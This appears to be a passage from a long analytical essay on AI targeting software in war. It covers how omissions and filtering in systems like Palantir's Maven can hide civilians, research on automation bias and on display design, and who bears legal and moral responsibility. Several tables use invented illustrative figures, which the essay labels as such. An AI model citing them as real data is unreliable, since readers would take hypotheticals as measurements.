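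Nobody will review all 300 solutions for each problem, so something has to cut them down to a handful. If software does this, it filters the options twice, first by which ones it generates and again by which ones it shows. The reasons for the second selection matter to the operator as much as the reasons for the first. A tool that keeps the five fastest plans may discard a slower one that would have put fewer people at risk.

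A "viable" plan may also be unsafe for civilians. Ohlund listed the factors the AI systems considered: risk, fuel, time constraints, force composition and route. "Risk" might include civilians, but a plan could do well on the other factors and still involve bombing a workshop with families upstairs. The DASH percentages therefore give little indication of how well either people or software protect civilians.

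A request for ways to strike would not normally produce a proposal not to strike. The human staff in DASH 2 had the same task and presumably planned attacks as well, so this isn't a fault of the machine. But a person who spends a quarter of an hour on a plan may start to doubt whether the attack is a good idea, and might tell the commander. The essay in War on the Rocks gives the example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is in secret talks about a ceasefire. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise, questions that a list of ten well-made attack plans doesn't address.

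An omission in a summary can carry over into the plans drafted from it. Suppose the second summary of the workshop goes to planning software, which drafts three options: an immediate strike, a strike at noon and a strike at three in the morning. It ranks the night strike first because that puts the fewest passers-by at risk, and an officer who wants to spare civilians chooses it for that reason. But if families live upstairs, they are most likely to all be at home at three in the morning. With the first summary, the software might have ranked the night strike last, or the officer might have noticed the words "possible families" and asked for a fourth option, another hour of watching the upper floor.

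## Designs meant to show operators more about civilians

Some newer tools are meant to find possible signs of civilians, such as an analyst's remark about washing on a balcony, in files that no officer would have had time to open. Software that summarises reports can also leave such remarks out. Other designs change how operators work with a system, for example by making them judge the evidence before they see a recommendation.

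### The case for letting software look for civilians

People overlook a lot of available information, as in the strike on a school in Minab. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blame human analysts for missing changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Reuters found the school even in Iranian business listings. A program could run that search equally thoroughly for every building on a list of 1,000.

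Past mistakes also tend to have causes that software could address. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses spent a decade studying how civilian casualties happen. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, a blog post that argues for automated checks, benvanroo writes that Lewis kept finding the same causes: misidentification, outdated intelligence, incomplete data on people's daily movements, and bad collateral damage estimates. Each is at least partly a problem of finding, dating or comparing information.

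The military already had some of the technology, in the form of computer vision that, according to Albergotti's sources, compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. But under common practice, reviewers would have sent a target for this comparison only after noticing an anomaly, so it couldn't reveal a change they had missed. If the software compared images of every target by default, an officer would see two pictures of the Minab site with their dates shown and the new walls marked. The software would also mark many new walls that don't matter, which someone would have to check.

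### Palantir's Target Workbench

Palantir engineers demonstrated a tool meant to show operators more about civilians at an AI exhibition in Washington in June 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two parts of the tool. The first, the Collateral Concern Check, searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians might be. It always checks the no-strike list. The customer chooses the other data sets, the radius and how many times staff must run the check.

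The second part is Target Workbench, an application for targeting staff with optional AI tools. These scan material that doesn't fit neatly into a database, such as news reports, aid workers' PDFs, photographs, videos and social media posts. When the software detects signs of civilians, the user confirms or rejects each detection, and the new data can go into later Collateral Concern Checks.

In the warehouse example, such a tool might have found the aid organisation's list of clinics if someone had given it access to the liaison officer's computer. But this account of the tool comes from its maker, and the demonstration included no test results. Palantir's brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) includes the disclaimer that "actual results and experiences may vary".

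The radius within which a system warns of protected places could matter as much as the AI. Suppose a town has five such places per square kilometre, scattered at random. About 15 per cent of targets would have at least one within 100 metres. At 500 metres, the figure would be 98 per cent, and staff would soon learn to click past the warning. The right radius depends on the weapon and on how accurately staff know the target's position, so one setting is unlikely to suit every strike.

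Another setting determines how the system treats detections that nobody has reviewed. If later checks count only confirmed detections, they ignore one that a busy officer never opened, just as if the officer had rejected it. Including unreviewed detections in these checks until somebody rejects them would be safer but would cause more false alarms.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, told the magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record. She also saw a tension between its speed and the need to assess thoroughly who is near a target. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, welcomed the tools but doubted that they would apply in a war with China, where there would be thousands of targets a day. He expected many of those targets to be far from civilians. A defence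 official quoted in the same article disagreed, saying that high speed increases the risk to civilians and that jamming could send weapons astray. The US strike on the school in Minab gives the official's view some support, because it happened during a campaign much closer to the scale Deptula had in mind.

### The checks added to Maven after Minab

After the strike, Palantir reportedly gave Maven a function to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and to flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports dozens of changes, including help for analysts in deciding whether a building is military or civilian, more open-source information about civilian activity, and stronger procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.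 Both articles rely on Bloomberg, so neither independently confirms the other.

Searching for reasons to disqualify a target could be a real improvement. Such a search would rank the children in the warehouse yard first, though they ranked near the bottom in a search for rockets.

Maven cannot correct the authoritative intelligence databases. If it flags a building as a probable school and an officer removes the building from today's target list, the old database entry remains until somebody changes it by hand, so another command could propose the same building next month. The analyst's 2019 remarks showed that noticing a change and updating the database can be separate jobs.

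The cuts to the civilian-harm teams may also have left too few people to handle automated warnings. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the full programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of people harmed. A defence official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* claimed that Maven offers a "better layer of protection". Neither side cites a measurement, and comparing the two may be the wrong test because people still have to investigate the warnings.

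### When a second check adds evidence

A check can make a target look safer to strike without providing any new information. Suppose a target list drawn from a database has 1,000 entries, and 20 of them describe civilian buildings as military. A second program that reads the type of building from the same database will repeat all 20 errors. The chance that any one entry is wrong is still 2 per cent after this check, although the screen now shows two green ticks.

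Now suppose the second program consults an outside source that reveals 70 per cent of the wrong entries and wrongly casts doubt on 5 per cent of the correct ones. The table shows the results for different sources, rounded to whole entries.

| What the second check reads | Wrong entries found | False flags | Wrong entries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same database | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Public listings | 14 | 49 | 6 |
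| Public listings and a directory copied from them | 14 | 49 | 6 |
| Public listings and independent recent imagery | 18 | 96 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but the danger in the third row is realistic. Online directories often copy one another, so five of them may amount to one source. In 2003, the Patriot crew had a similar problem when they checked a missile label with a query whose result the software had already used.

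The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. This could have helped at Minab, where the school was in public listings. It would be less useful for protecting a family that had recently moved into a warehouse, because no directory would list them.

A check of the same database can still be useful. It could show the officer that nobody has updated an entry for seven years, or that two fields contradict each other. The age of an entry doesn't reveal what the building is now, but like "Area not searched" on the pilot's map, it shows the officer how little to trust the label. The display would need to distinguish the two kinds of check, because an officer who sees "two checks passed" may become more confident for no good reason, as the drone operators did when the robot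 happened to agree with them.

Each outside source also adds work. At half an hour per flag, the 63 flags from public listings alone would take about 32 hours, or roughly four working days for the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team.

### Outside evidence on Maven

No independent test of Target Workbench or of Maven's new checks appears to be public. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites a Defense Department figure of roughly 60 per cent for Maven's accuracy in identifying objects. That figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms, and accuracy in recognising military equipment would be a poor guide to how well software finds families.

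The closest thing to an outside evaluation is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of an early version of Maven for the monitoring group Airwars. It found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm after it reached Somalia in December 2017. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven's arrival, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

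Most of this increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. That rate may have risen for reasons unrelated to software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so although the figures are evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, they don't establish that it made them more dangerous.

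Software that detects what human observers miss protects civilians only if it also shows evidence that they are civilians. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends, both killed, were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, the software correctly found a vehicle but gave no sign of who was in it, and the three men would have been safer if it had missed them.

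### Telling operators how reliable the system is

A simpler remedy is to tell operators how often the system is right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested this with 24 people in a simulated combat task. Their aid imitated an identification friend or foe (IFF) device for ground troops, which queries soldiers' transponders and labels anyone who doesn't reply as "unknown". An "unknown" person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

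The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants what it was. They then measured how much the aid shifted people's general tendency to shoot or hold fire. Participants who were told the reliability adjusted this tendency more appropriately than those who had to work out the reliability themselves. This remedy probably takes less of operators' time than the others, since reading a number is almost instant.

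Labelling an "unknown" reading with the chance that the person is an enemy works only if the number is right for the place. Suppose 100 soldiers on a battlefield without civilians fail to reply to the device, of whom 80 are enemies and 20 are friends with faulty transponders. An "unknown" is then an enemy 80 per cent of the time. If the same soldiers are in a town with 80 civilians, none of whom carries a transponder, the figure drops to 44 per cent. The device works as before, but a label that still said "80 per cent" would overstate the chance of an enemy and get civilians killed.

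Feedback meant to correct people's trust has a weaker record. Romeo and Conti cite a 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which it did not help. They also cite Duan and colleagues (2024), who found that people tend to carry trust from one AI system to the next. So an officer who learned that last year's version was reliable may need to be told explicitly that nobody has tested the new one in the city where it is being used.

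### Showing reasons and uncertainty

A system can also show why it recommends something. Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants controlled a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent offered them two plans for each mission and recommended one. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed the plans, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the highest added its predictions and their uncertainty.

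The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more. Their workload did not rise, and neither did their response time, which transparency usually increases.

Studies of newer systems are more discouraging. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Complex explanations added to people's mental load in one study, and in another, very simple ones made people especially likely to follow wrong advice. Offering explanations in several formats didn't significantly help people detect errors.

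In a study of radiologists by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), coloured overlays showed which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The overlays improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to lead to over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. A visual explanation like this also directs attention, so it could have the same effect as the red diamond on the rocket store.

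Explanations can still be useful for other reasons. Vered, Livni and colleagues tested them in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, using a game called Coloured Trails and a mock radiology exercise. People who saw explanations were no less prone to automation bias, and in some cases more so, but they finished sooner and were often more accurate. If an AI is usually right, people who follow it faster will usually do better. As in the NASA experiment, better average performance can hide worse performance on the few cases where the AI is wrong.

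These results may differ because of what people could compare the explanation with. In the vehicle experiment, they had outside information that the agent had not taken into account, so seeing its reasoning could show them what it had missed. An officer who has only the material that the system selected will probably find its reasoning sound. "Naval facility, high priority, matches the commander's aims" would have been a clear and honest explanation for the target at Minab, but a display that also showed when the information was last updated would have been more useful.

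Showing operators the system's reasons also helps only if they stop to read them. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". He could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. An explanation might have helped him, but at that pace he might not have read it.

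### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to slow such a person down is to withhold the recommendation at first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), whose experiment Romeo and Conti summarise, tested three ways of doing this. People had to ask for the recommendation, wait for it, or make a decision before seeing it, which they could then revise. The experiment compared these versions with a condition without AI and with two ordinary displays, which showed the recommendation immediately with either an explanation or a measure of uncertainty.

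When the AI was right, both approaches worked about equally well. When it was wrong, people relied on it significantly less with the versions that made them ask, wait or decide first. They also found these versions more demanding and liked them less. Across the experiment, people tended to perform worse with the systems they rated highly. A military that chooses software by asking officers which display they prefer might therefore reject the safer one.

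Having people judge before they see the AI's advice can also reduce accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that doctors who saw the advice first were more accurate overall, although wrong advice influenced them more. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer, and if the AI agreed with them, they could later rely on it too much.

People who decide first can still be swayed by bad advice. Participants in the West Point and robot experiments all answered before hearing from the adviser, and some still abandoned correct answers. More time may help. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that people resisted the AI's influence better when they had longer to look at the evidence before the advice, and that a short deadline after it made the influence stronger.

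For targeting, the harder problem is getting an officer's judgment before the officer sees any advice, because a folder titled "naval headquarters" is already a recommendation of sorts. A military could instead show someone a recent image without the label and ask what the building is. If that person answered "a school", the answer would contradict the label, which the database alone could not do. At two minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, or a little over three hours for each of ten people. The check wouldn't help if the image was old or if a family was under a roof, but testing it would take little time.

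### Requiring officers to verify

The effort people put into checking an AI's recommendations seems to matter more than the quality of the system's explanations. Romeo and Conti base this conclusion partly on a study by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in which people used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. Those who reviewed the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. People who heard about possible AI errors checked more, but stressing their responsibility made no significant difference. Careful people may also judge applicants better, which could explain part of the link between checking and accuracy.

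Telling commanders which errors a system makes and giving them a quick way to check for those errors would be more practical than reminding them that they are responsible, a common answer to worries about military AI. An earlier review cited by Romeo and Conti found that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. An officer can check a target in seconds if a recent image opens next to its database entry, but few will request the image from another agency with 300 targets waiting.

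In the dashboard study, heavily condensed displays led people to check less, but their decisions were no worse, which complicates this argument. Condensing may do little harm when the summary keeps the information the decision depends on. But the Gaza map gave a whole block of houses one colour, and a summary like this can be accurate on average while being dangerously wrong about a particular house.

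A requirement to verify every target can also become a formality. Even when experimenters told Skitka's students that they must check the aid, the students missed just as many of the events it didn't announce. A stricter rule could require the officer to enter details found only in the evidence, such as the date of the latest image and what is visible beside the building. The software could then block the target from going forward until the officer answers. An officer in a hurry might still copy the answer from an earlier form.

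Officers also have to verify targets without a warning. In a 2024 study by Matzen and colleagues, people had more trouble noticing that an AI had missed something than noticing a false alarm. If officers check only flagged targets, they will spend their time on the errors that are easier to catch. Checking a random sample of unflagged targets could help them find what the software missed, and would let them estimate how often it misses something.

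### Training

Training helps, but it probably needs to cover the work itself as well as the AI. Kücking and colleagues (2024) tested 210 nurses and doctors who used an AI system to assess wounds. Those with training in wound care and better diagnostic skills were less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong. This fits the West Point result, in which knowledge of AI did not predict who resisted wrong advice. For targeting, such training would mean practising how to recognise a school from above or spot signs that families have moved into a workshop.

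Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by automated advice. Bond and colleagues (2018) asked 30 doctors to read heart tracings with and without an automated diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from about 85 to 42 per cent among specialists in training and from 86 to 27 per cent among the other doctors.

The order of lessons may matter too. In a study by Nourani and colleagues (2022), people who first saw a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated it. A course that began with Minab might teach officers to check labels carefully but also to dismiss correct warnings about civilians. From the start, instructors could mix cases where the software does well with cases where it fails, and include some where it shows nothing, so that officers practise looking without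 a prompt.

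## Who is responsible when the system left something out

Training can help officers only with evidence they can access. Suppose the warehouse software never received the footage of the two families, an officer approved the strike in good faith, and the families died. Many people contributed to those deaths, including whoever chose the software's sources, and most of them never knew the families existed.

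"Responsible" has several meanings here. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes a person's duties (role responsibility) from how much the person's actions contributed to the outcome (causal responsibility). Legal and moral responsibility are different from both. An officer may have the duty to approve strikes, have little influence on which buildings the aircraft hit, and still be taken to court over one of them.

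### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. An attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States, Israel and Iran never ratified the protocol, but the core of the duty binds them as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, cites Rule 15 in the Red Cross study of that law.

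"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A crew under fire therefore has to do less checking than a staff with weeks to prepare.

The law also requires that commanders be judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what investigators find later. Without this standard, anyone who unknowingly hit a family could be guilty of a crime, and commanders could not lawfully act under uncertainty.

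The standard creates a problem when software determines what information is available. For example, two armies might attack the same town. The first has connected its targeting software to an aid organisation's list of clinics, and its commander sees a warning, misjudges it and hits a clinic. The second has not connected the list, so its commander sees no warning and hits the same clinic. If "available" meant "on the screen", the second commander would have the better defence, and an army could improve its legal position by giving its commanders less information.

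Under the law, information can be reasonably available even if nobody has displayed it, like the clinic list on the liaison officer's computer. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders have to decide on information "from all sources" reasonably available to them, which covers more than one screen. The duty to do everything feasible also requires them to look for information they haven't been shown. An investigator would ask what it would have taken to find the missing fact. Finding out about the clinic might have taken one phone call, but there may have been no practical way to find out about a family that moved into a building an hour before the strike. In that case, their deaths, however terrible, need not involve a breach of this duty.

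How far an officer may rely on software for these judgements is unsettled. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law of war allows people to use automated tools for parts of them, within some limit. Some lawyers read Article 57 as prescribing an analysis that software might one day do as well as a person. Even under that reading, the analysis must include the right facts, so the reading would not excuse leaving out a source.

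### From the cockpit to the state

The duty to verify a target differs for each person involved in a strike. A pilot whose map shows no civilians can do little to check it without the time or equipment for a second search. But if the pilot notices washing on a line, a sign that people may live there, the pilot may have to break off the attack.

A pilot who has read "Area not searched" on the map can no longer claim to have believed that the farm was clear. Better information can therefore expose the pilot to more blame, which gives a military a bad incentive to keep displays vague. A rule requiring such a label would remove that incentive.

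The approving commander has more options, such as asking for another hour of surveillance or a second source. Commanders also tend to know more about a system's general weaknesses than about any single error. A commander who has never heard of the families in the annexe may still know that target entries are often years old and that nobody has checked this one. The UN mission's finding of recklessness over the school in Minab concerned this kind of awareness. But a commander may have inherited software with a threshold that he or she cannot see or change.

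The database owner is harder to fit into Article 57. Someone who maintains records for a whole command does not plan any particular attack, and may have left the job years before the strike. A criminal court would struggle to connect that person's state of mind to it. Yet one uncorrected entry can mislead every planner who opens it. In the Minab case an analyst noticed the change and recorded it, so it would be unfair to blame "intelligence staff" in general. The failure belonged to whoever had the job of connecting the analyst's tool to the main database or, if nobody had that job, to whoever should have assigned it. An armed force can deal with this by naming an officer who must resolve each reported change by a set date, and disciplining that officer for missing the date, whether or not anyone has died.

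A developer can fairly say, as Palantir does, that the customer owns the data. That is a defence when a label in the database is wrong, but not when the display leads users to think the software has checked the label. The developer knows what the program searches for and can easily tell users on the screen. If the military asked for a particular threshold, though, the official who approved it is responsible for that choice.

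*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) describes two ways civil courts can handle such a case. Under the general rule, a claimant who shows that something more probably than not caused the damage recovers in full. The developer would therefore pay nothing if there was a 45 per cent chance that the missing warning caused the deaths, but would pay for all the damage if the chance was 55 per cent. Comparative responsibility instead divides the damages according to each party's contribution. Relatives of people killed in a foreign war may find no court that will hear them, so these rules are more useful for thinking about the problem than for predicting what the relatives would receive.

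The state is responsible for its armed forces as a whole, so holding it responsible doesn't require finding one guilty individual among dozens who each did something slightly wrong. This matters most for omissions. The state also made choices that no officer could have made, such as how many people review targets and which databases it pays to connect. But states mostly investigate themselves, which weakens this form of accountability. Blanchard and Bruun warn that using AI outputs early in targeting can make it harder to trace how a decision to attack came about, which would hamper even an honest inquiry. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, argues that the law of war demands taking the strike seriously in order to learn from it, reform and prevent the next failure. That is difficult for anyone outside the state's own ministry if the state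 publishes nothing.

### Who deserves the blame

States agree that people cannot transfer responsibility for legal decisions to a machine. Their agreement does not settle which person should be held responsible.

The simplest view is that whoever approves the strike stays fully responsible. There are good reasons for this view. Approval is a decision, and an officer who doubts the evidence can refuse. If officers could blame the software whenever something went wrong, some of them would stop checking the evidence. A family seeking justice would also know whom to hold responsible.

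But this person may have had the least chance of discovering the omission. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator who had little control over a failure can take the blame for it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The officer who approved the warehouse strike would fit this description well.

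Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes where blame tends to fall, but an operator who is blamed may still deserve some of it. On the Vincennes, the adviser did not look at the read-out in front of him that showed the airliner's height. A poor display made his mistake more likely, but calling him only a crumple zone would overlook a check he could have made in a second. The term fits best when the operator had neither the evidence nor a practical way to get it.

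Mary Cummings, who tested the prototype for redirecting Tomahawk missiles, was concerned that the interface of an automated system can create a "moral buffer", a distance between people and the consequences of their actions that makes them feel less accountable. Approving a strike by clicking a button beside a red diamond can feel like office work. On this view, designers share responsibility because they decide how approval looks and feels.

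Cadets in the drone experiment rated their own responsibility lower when an AI advised them. But it is not clear that people who feel less responsible also check less, and some distance may even help. The Israeli officer who preferred a statistical mechanism to a grieving soldier made roughly that argument. The idea that AI buffers people from responsibility also explains omissions less well than wrong recommendations, because an officer who never learned that a family was in the annexe cannot feel distant from that danger.

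A third view is that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues for it in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, a chapter about command. He starts from a 2016 match at the board game Go between a computer program and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, the program made a move that it estimated a human would make once in 10,000 times. The move baffled expert commentators, and one judge at first thought it was bad, but it probably won the program the game.

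Simpson expects military software to produce plans of this kind, such as sending a tank into streets where doctrine calls for infantry. The commander cannot judge such a plan by the usual principles, because it breaks them. She can judge it only by how reliable the system is in general, and establishing that was the job of the people who tested it and approved it for use. Simpson concludes that she is not to blame for a bad result if she uses the system as instructed. He extends this to unsurprising recommendations, and accepts that she would then deserve no praise for victories either.

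Blame, if there is any, falls mainly on those who authorise and regulate the system, but even they may have done nothing wrong. Simpson argues this from "wide proportionality", which weighs the expected harm to innocent people, including harm from the system's mistakes, against the good its use should achieve. For lethal autonomous weapons, he adds that the risk to civilians must be lower than it would be from a military without them, and as low as technology allows. A system that met these conditions could still kill a family by mistake, and he thinks this could be a tragedy for which no one is to blame.

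Simpson also considers an objection from medicine. Patients may reasonably turn down a computer's advice because they want a treatment that somebody can explain, even if the advice offers better odds. He replies that patients may take that risk for themselves, but a commander takes risks with other people's lives, so she has a duty to follow the system if it is known to achieve the mission with less danger to troops and civilians.

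This reply is convincing where the system does have a better record. A more serious difficulty is that Go players can see every stone, while a targeting system has incomplete information. Simpson mentions this feature of Go in passing, when he contrasts it with a computer game in which players have only part of the information. The system's plan may be brilliant for the town recorded in its database but disastrous if a naval headquarters there has since become a school. Even if the commander cannot judge the strategy, she can ask who uses the building. Simpson's argument therefore relieves her of much of the blame for following a plan she could not assess, but of much less for failing to verify the facts behind it.

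Leaving reliability to the people who approved the system has a similar problem. Simpson acknowledges that no training reproduces a real enemy, who keeps adapting. Civilians adapt too, by fleeing, returning and crowding into the houses that seem safest. A test result from last year may no longer hold, and the commander in the field could be the first to notice.

For omissions, shared responsibility seems the most defensible of these positions, provided that one party's failure does not lessen another's. If the officer could have made the phone call about the clinic, the officer is no less responsible because the developer failed to show that the map lacked a clinic list. Each had their own duty. This position also doesn't require that someone be at fault. If the software's makers disclosed its limits, the staff searched every source they reasonably could, and the officer checked, Simpson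 may be right that nobody is to blame.

In practice, it is harder to hold anyone responsible for an omission than for an ignored warning. Douer and Meyer cite the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to an unauthorised trader in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and the chief executive and two heads of trading resigned. If the software had suppressed that warning as probably false, the bank would have lost the same amount, but the inquiry would have found no ignored warning.

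### Measuring the operator's influence

Douer and Meyer's 2018 paper proposes a way to calculate how much an operator contributes. The idea is to look at many past decisions and ask how well someone could predict the operator's action from the system's output alone. If the prediction is always right, the operator adds nothing. For a system that sorts objects into two classes, the formula is:

score = H(action | output) / H(action)

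H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about whether the operator will strike or hold that remains once the system's output is known, and the bottom is that uncertainty before the output is known. Their general formula accounts for everything the automation acquired, analysed and selected, but for a simple classifier it reduces to this fraction.

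Suppose the system recommends "strike" and "hold" equally often, and the operator departs from each recommendation at the same rate. H(action) is then 1. If the operator departs 5 per cent of the time, the top of the fraction is −0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29.

| How often the operator departs from the output | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 5% of the time | 0.29 |
| 25% of the time | 0.81 |
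| 50% of the time | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The score differs from the share of decisions that the operator changed. It rises steeply at first because even rare departures make the operator noticeably harder to predict. In the last two rows, an operator who ignores the system and tosses a coin gets the maximum score, while one who always does the opposite of what it recommends scores zero, because the output still predicts every action.

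Douer and Meyer claim to measure only causal responsibility. Their score measures an operator's influence, in the sense of independence from the system. It does not measure guilt, because the formula does not include what the person knew, intended or had a duty to find out. An operator who overrides a quarter of the recommendations to spare civilians can therefore get the same score, 0.81, as one who overrides a quarter at random. An officer who knows that a system is faulty and obeys it anyway scores 0, although knowingly approving unlawful strikes would be a serious crime.

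The score also depends on whether it includes the cases the software filtered out. Suppose software examines 1,000 buildings and proposes 100 of them as targets. An officer rejects 5 of the 100 and approves the rest. If an investigator counts only the 100 buildings the officer saw, the score is 1, because the output was "strike" every time and so doesn't help predict which five the officer would reject. If the investigator includes the 900 buildings the software discarded, the score drops to about 0.06, even though the officer did the same work. An armed force that wanted to show that its officers were in control could quote the first figure, so anyone who publishes such a score should say which cases it includes.

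Even with sound figures, a person in the process may mean little. In Douer and Meyer's model of a weapon that classifies targets, the human score falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects. The result is the same whether the person must approve each attack or can only stop it. They conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading. The model assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is, and it leaves out time pressure, which could make approving attacks very different from stopping them in practice.

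People can keep more influence over a decision than they should when a machine is much better at the task than they are. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, gave 60 students a simulated factory job. The students judged whether a product was defective from the length of a rectangle, helped by a red or green light from an automatic classifier. In most conditions, their responsibility scores were fairly close to the model's predictions. The exception was students who were poor at telling good products from bad but had an accurate classifier. The model predicted a score of 12 per cent for them, but their measured score was 46 per cent. These students would have done better by following the light and ignoring the rectangle. A rule requiring operators to reach a minimum score could therefore make decisions worse, unless the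 operators had good evidence of their own.

The score cannot settle responsibility for a single strike, because it is calculated from the pattern of many decisions. Douer and Meyer's 2023 paper offers two other measures for a single past event. One estimates how much of the final probability came from the person's own observations and how much from the system. The other rates how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew and how they valued each possible outcome.

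In the paper's worked example, a system flags an object as a "signal", the thing it is meant to detect. The object is 72 per cent likely to be a signal given the system's output alone, 1 per cent likely given the person's own observation alone, and 8 per cent likely given both. By the paper's measure, the person supplied 79 per cent of the information. Rejecting the alarm was entirely reasonable, although the object was in fact a signal.

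The first measure captures the position of the pilot with the empty map well, since a pilot who made no observation of his or her own would score 0. The second measure is less helpful because it takes the person's information and values as given. An officer who never saw the families in the annexe could get the top score for the strike that killed them, which brings back the problem of the commander who knows less and has the better defence. An officer who cared nothing for civilians could also be rated perfectly reasonable. An investigator could use the values that the law requires instead, but would then have to put a number on a civilian's life.

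The reasonableness score even depends on the units used to measure gains and losses. In the worked example, accepting the alarm scores almost 0. Dividing all the gains and losses by ten raises that score to 0.20, although it doesn't change which option is better. A court should not rely on the score without knowing how the expert chose the units.

### What current rules cover

The best-known national rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Software that only ranks buildings and leaves the attack to people does not fit the directive's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon. One could argue that nobody can exercise appropriate judgement about evidence a filter has removed, and a future version of the directive could include this principle. But the requirement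 applies to the weapon, and a wrong entry in a target database can mislead the crew of an ordinary bomber just as easily.

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has a similar limit. Its text on automation bias addresses a real danger, but its mandate covers autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun found in June 2025 that no international forum was dedicated to decision-support systems. They set out three options: adding these systems to the existing talks, starting new talks, or taking no special approach. Adding them would use a decade of expertise but might dilute the talks, because decision support extends to logistics, forecasting and much else.

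Extending the text on automation bias would do little for an operator who could not reach the missing evidence. Audit trails, which Blanchard and Bruun count among the commonly agreed measures for autonomous weapons, look more promising. To cover omissions, they would have to record what the software displayed, what it discarded and which sources it never searched.

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review new weapons, and new means and methods of warfare, under its Article 36. It is unclear whether this requirement covers decision-support software. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it does if the software is part of a weapons platform or influences how forces use weapons. On that view, lawyers would examine a targeting system before its first use and could ask about its sources and thresholds. The review would lose much of its value if a later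 update changed the sources or thresholds and nobody reviewed the system again.

Britain has long said that its weapons will always remain under human control, but that promise concerns the weapon more than the information behind the decision. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties in the country's current plans, and about the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. If a ministry does not count the civilians its strikes kill, it cannot compare those deaths with what its officers saw beforehand, so it cannot learn which people its software tends to miss.
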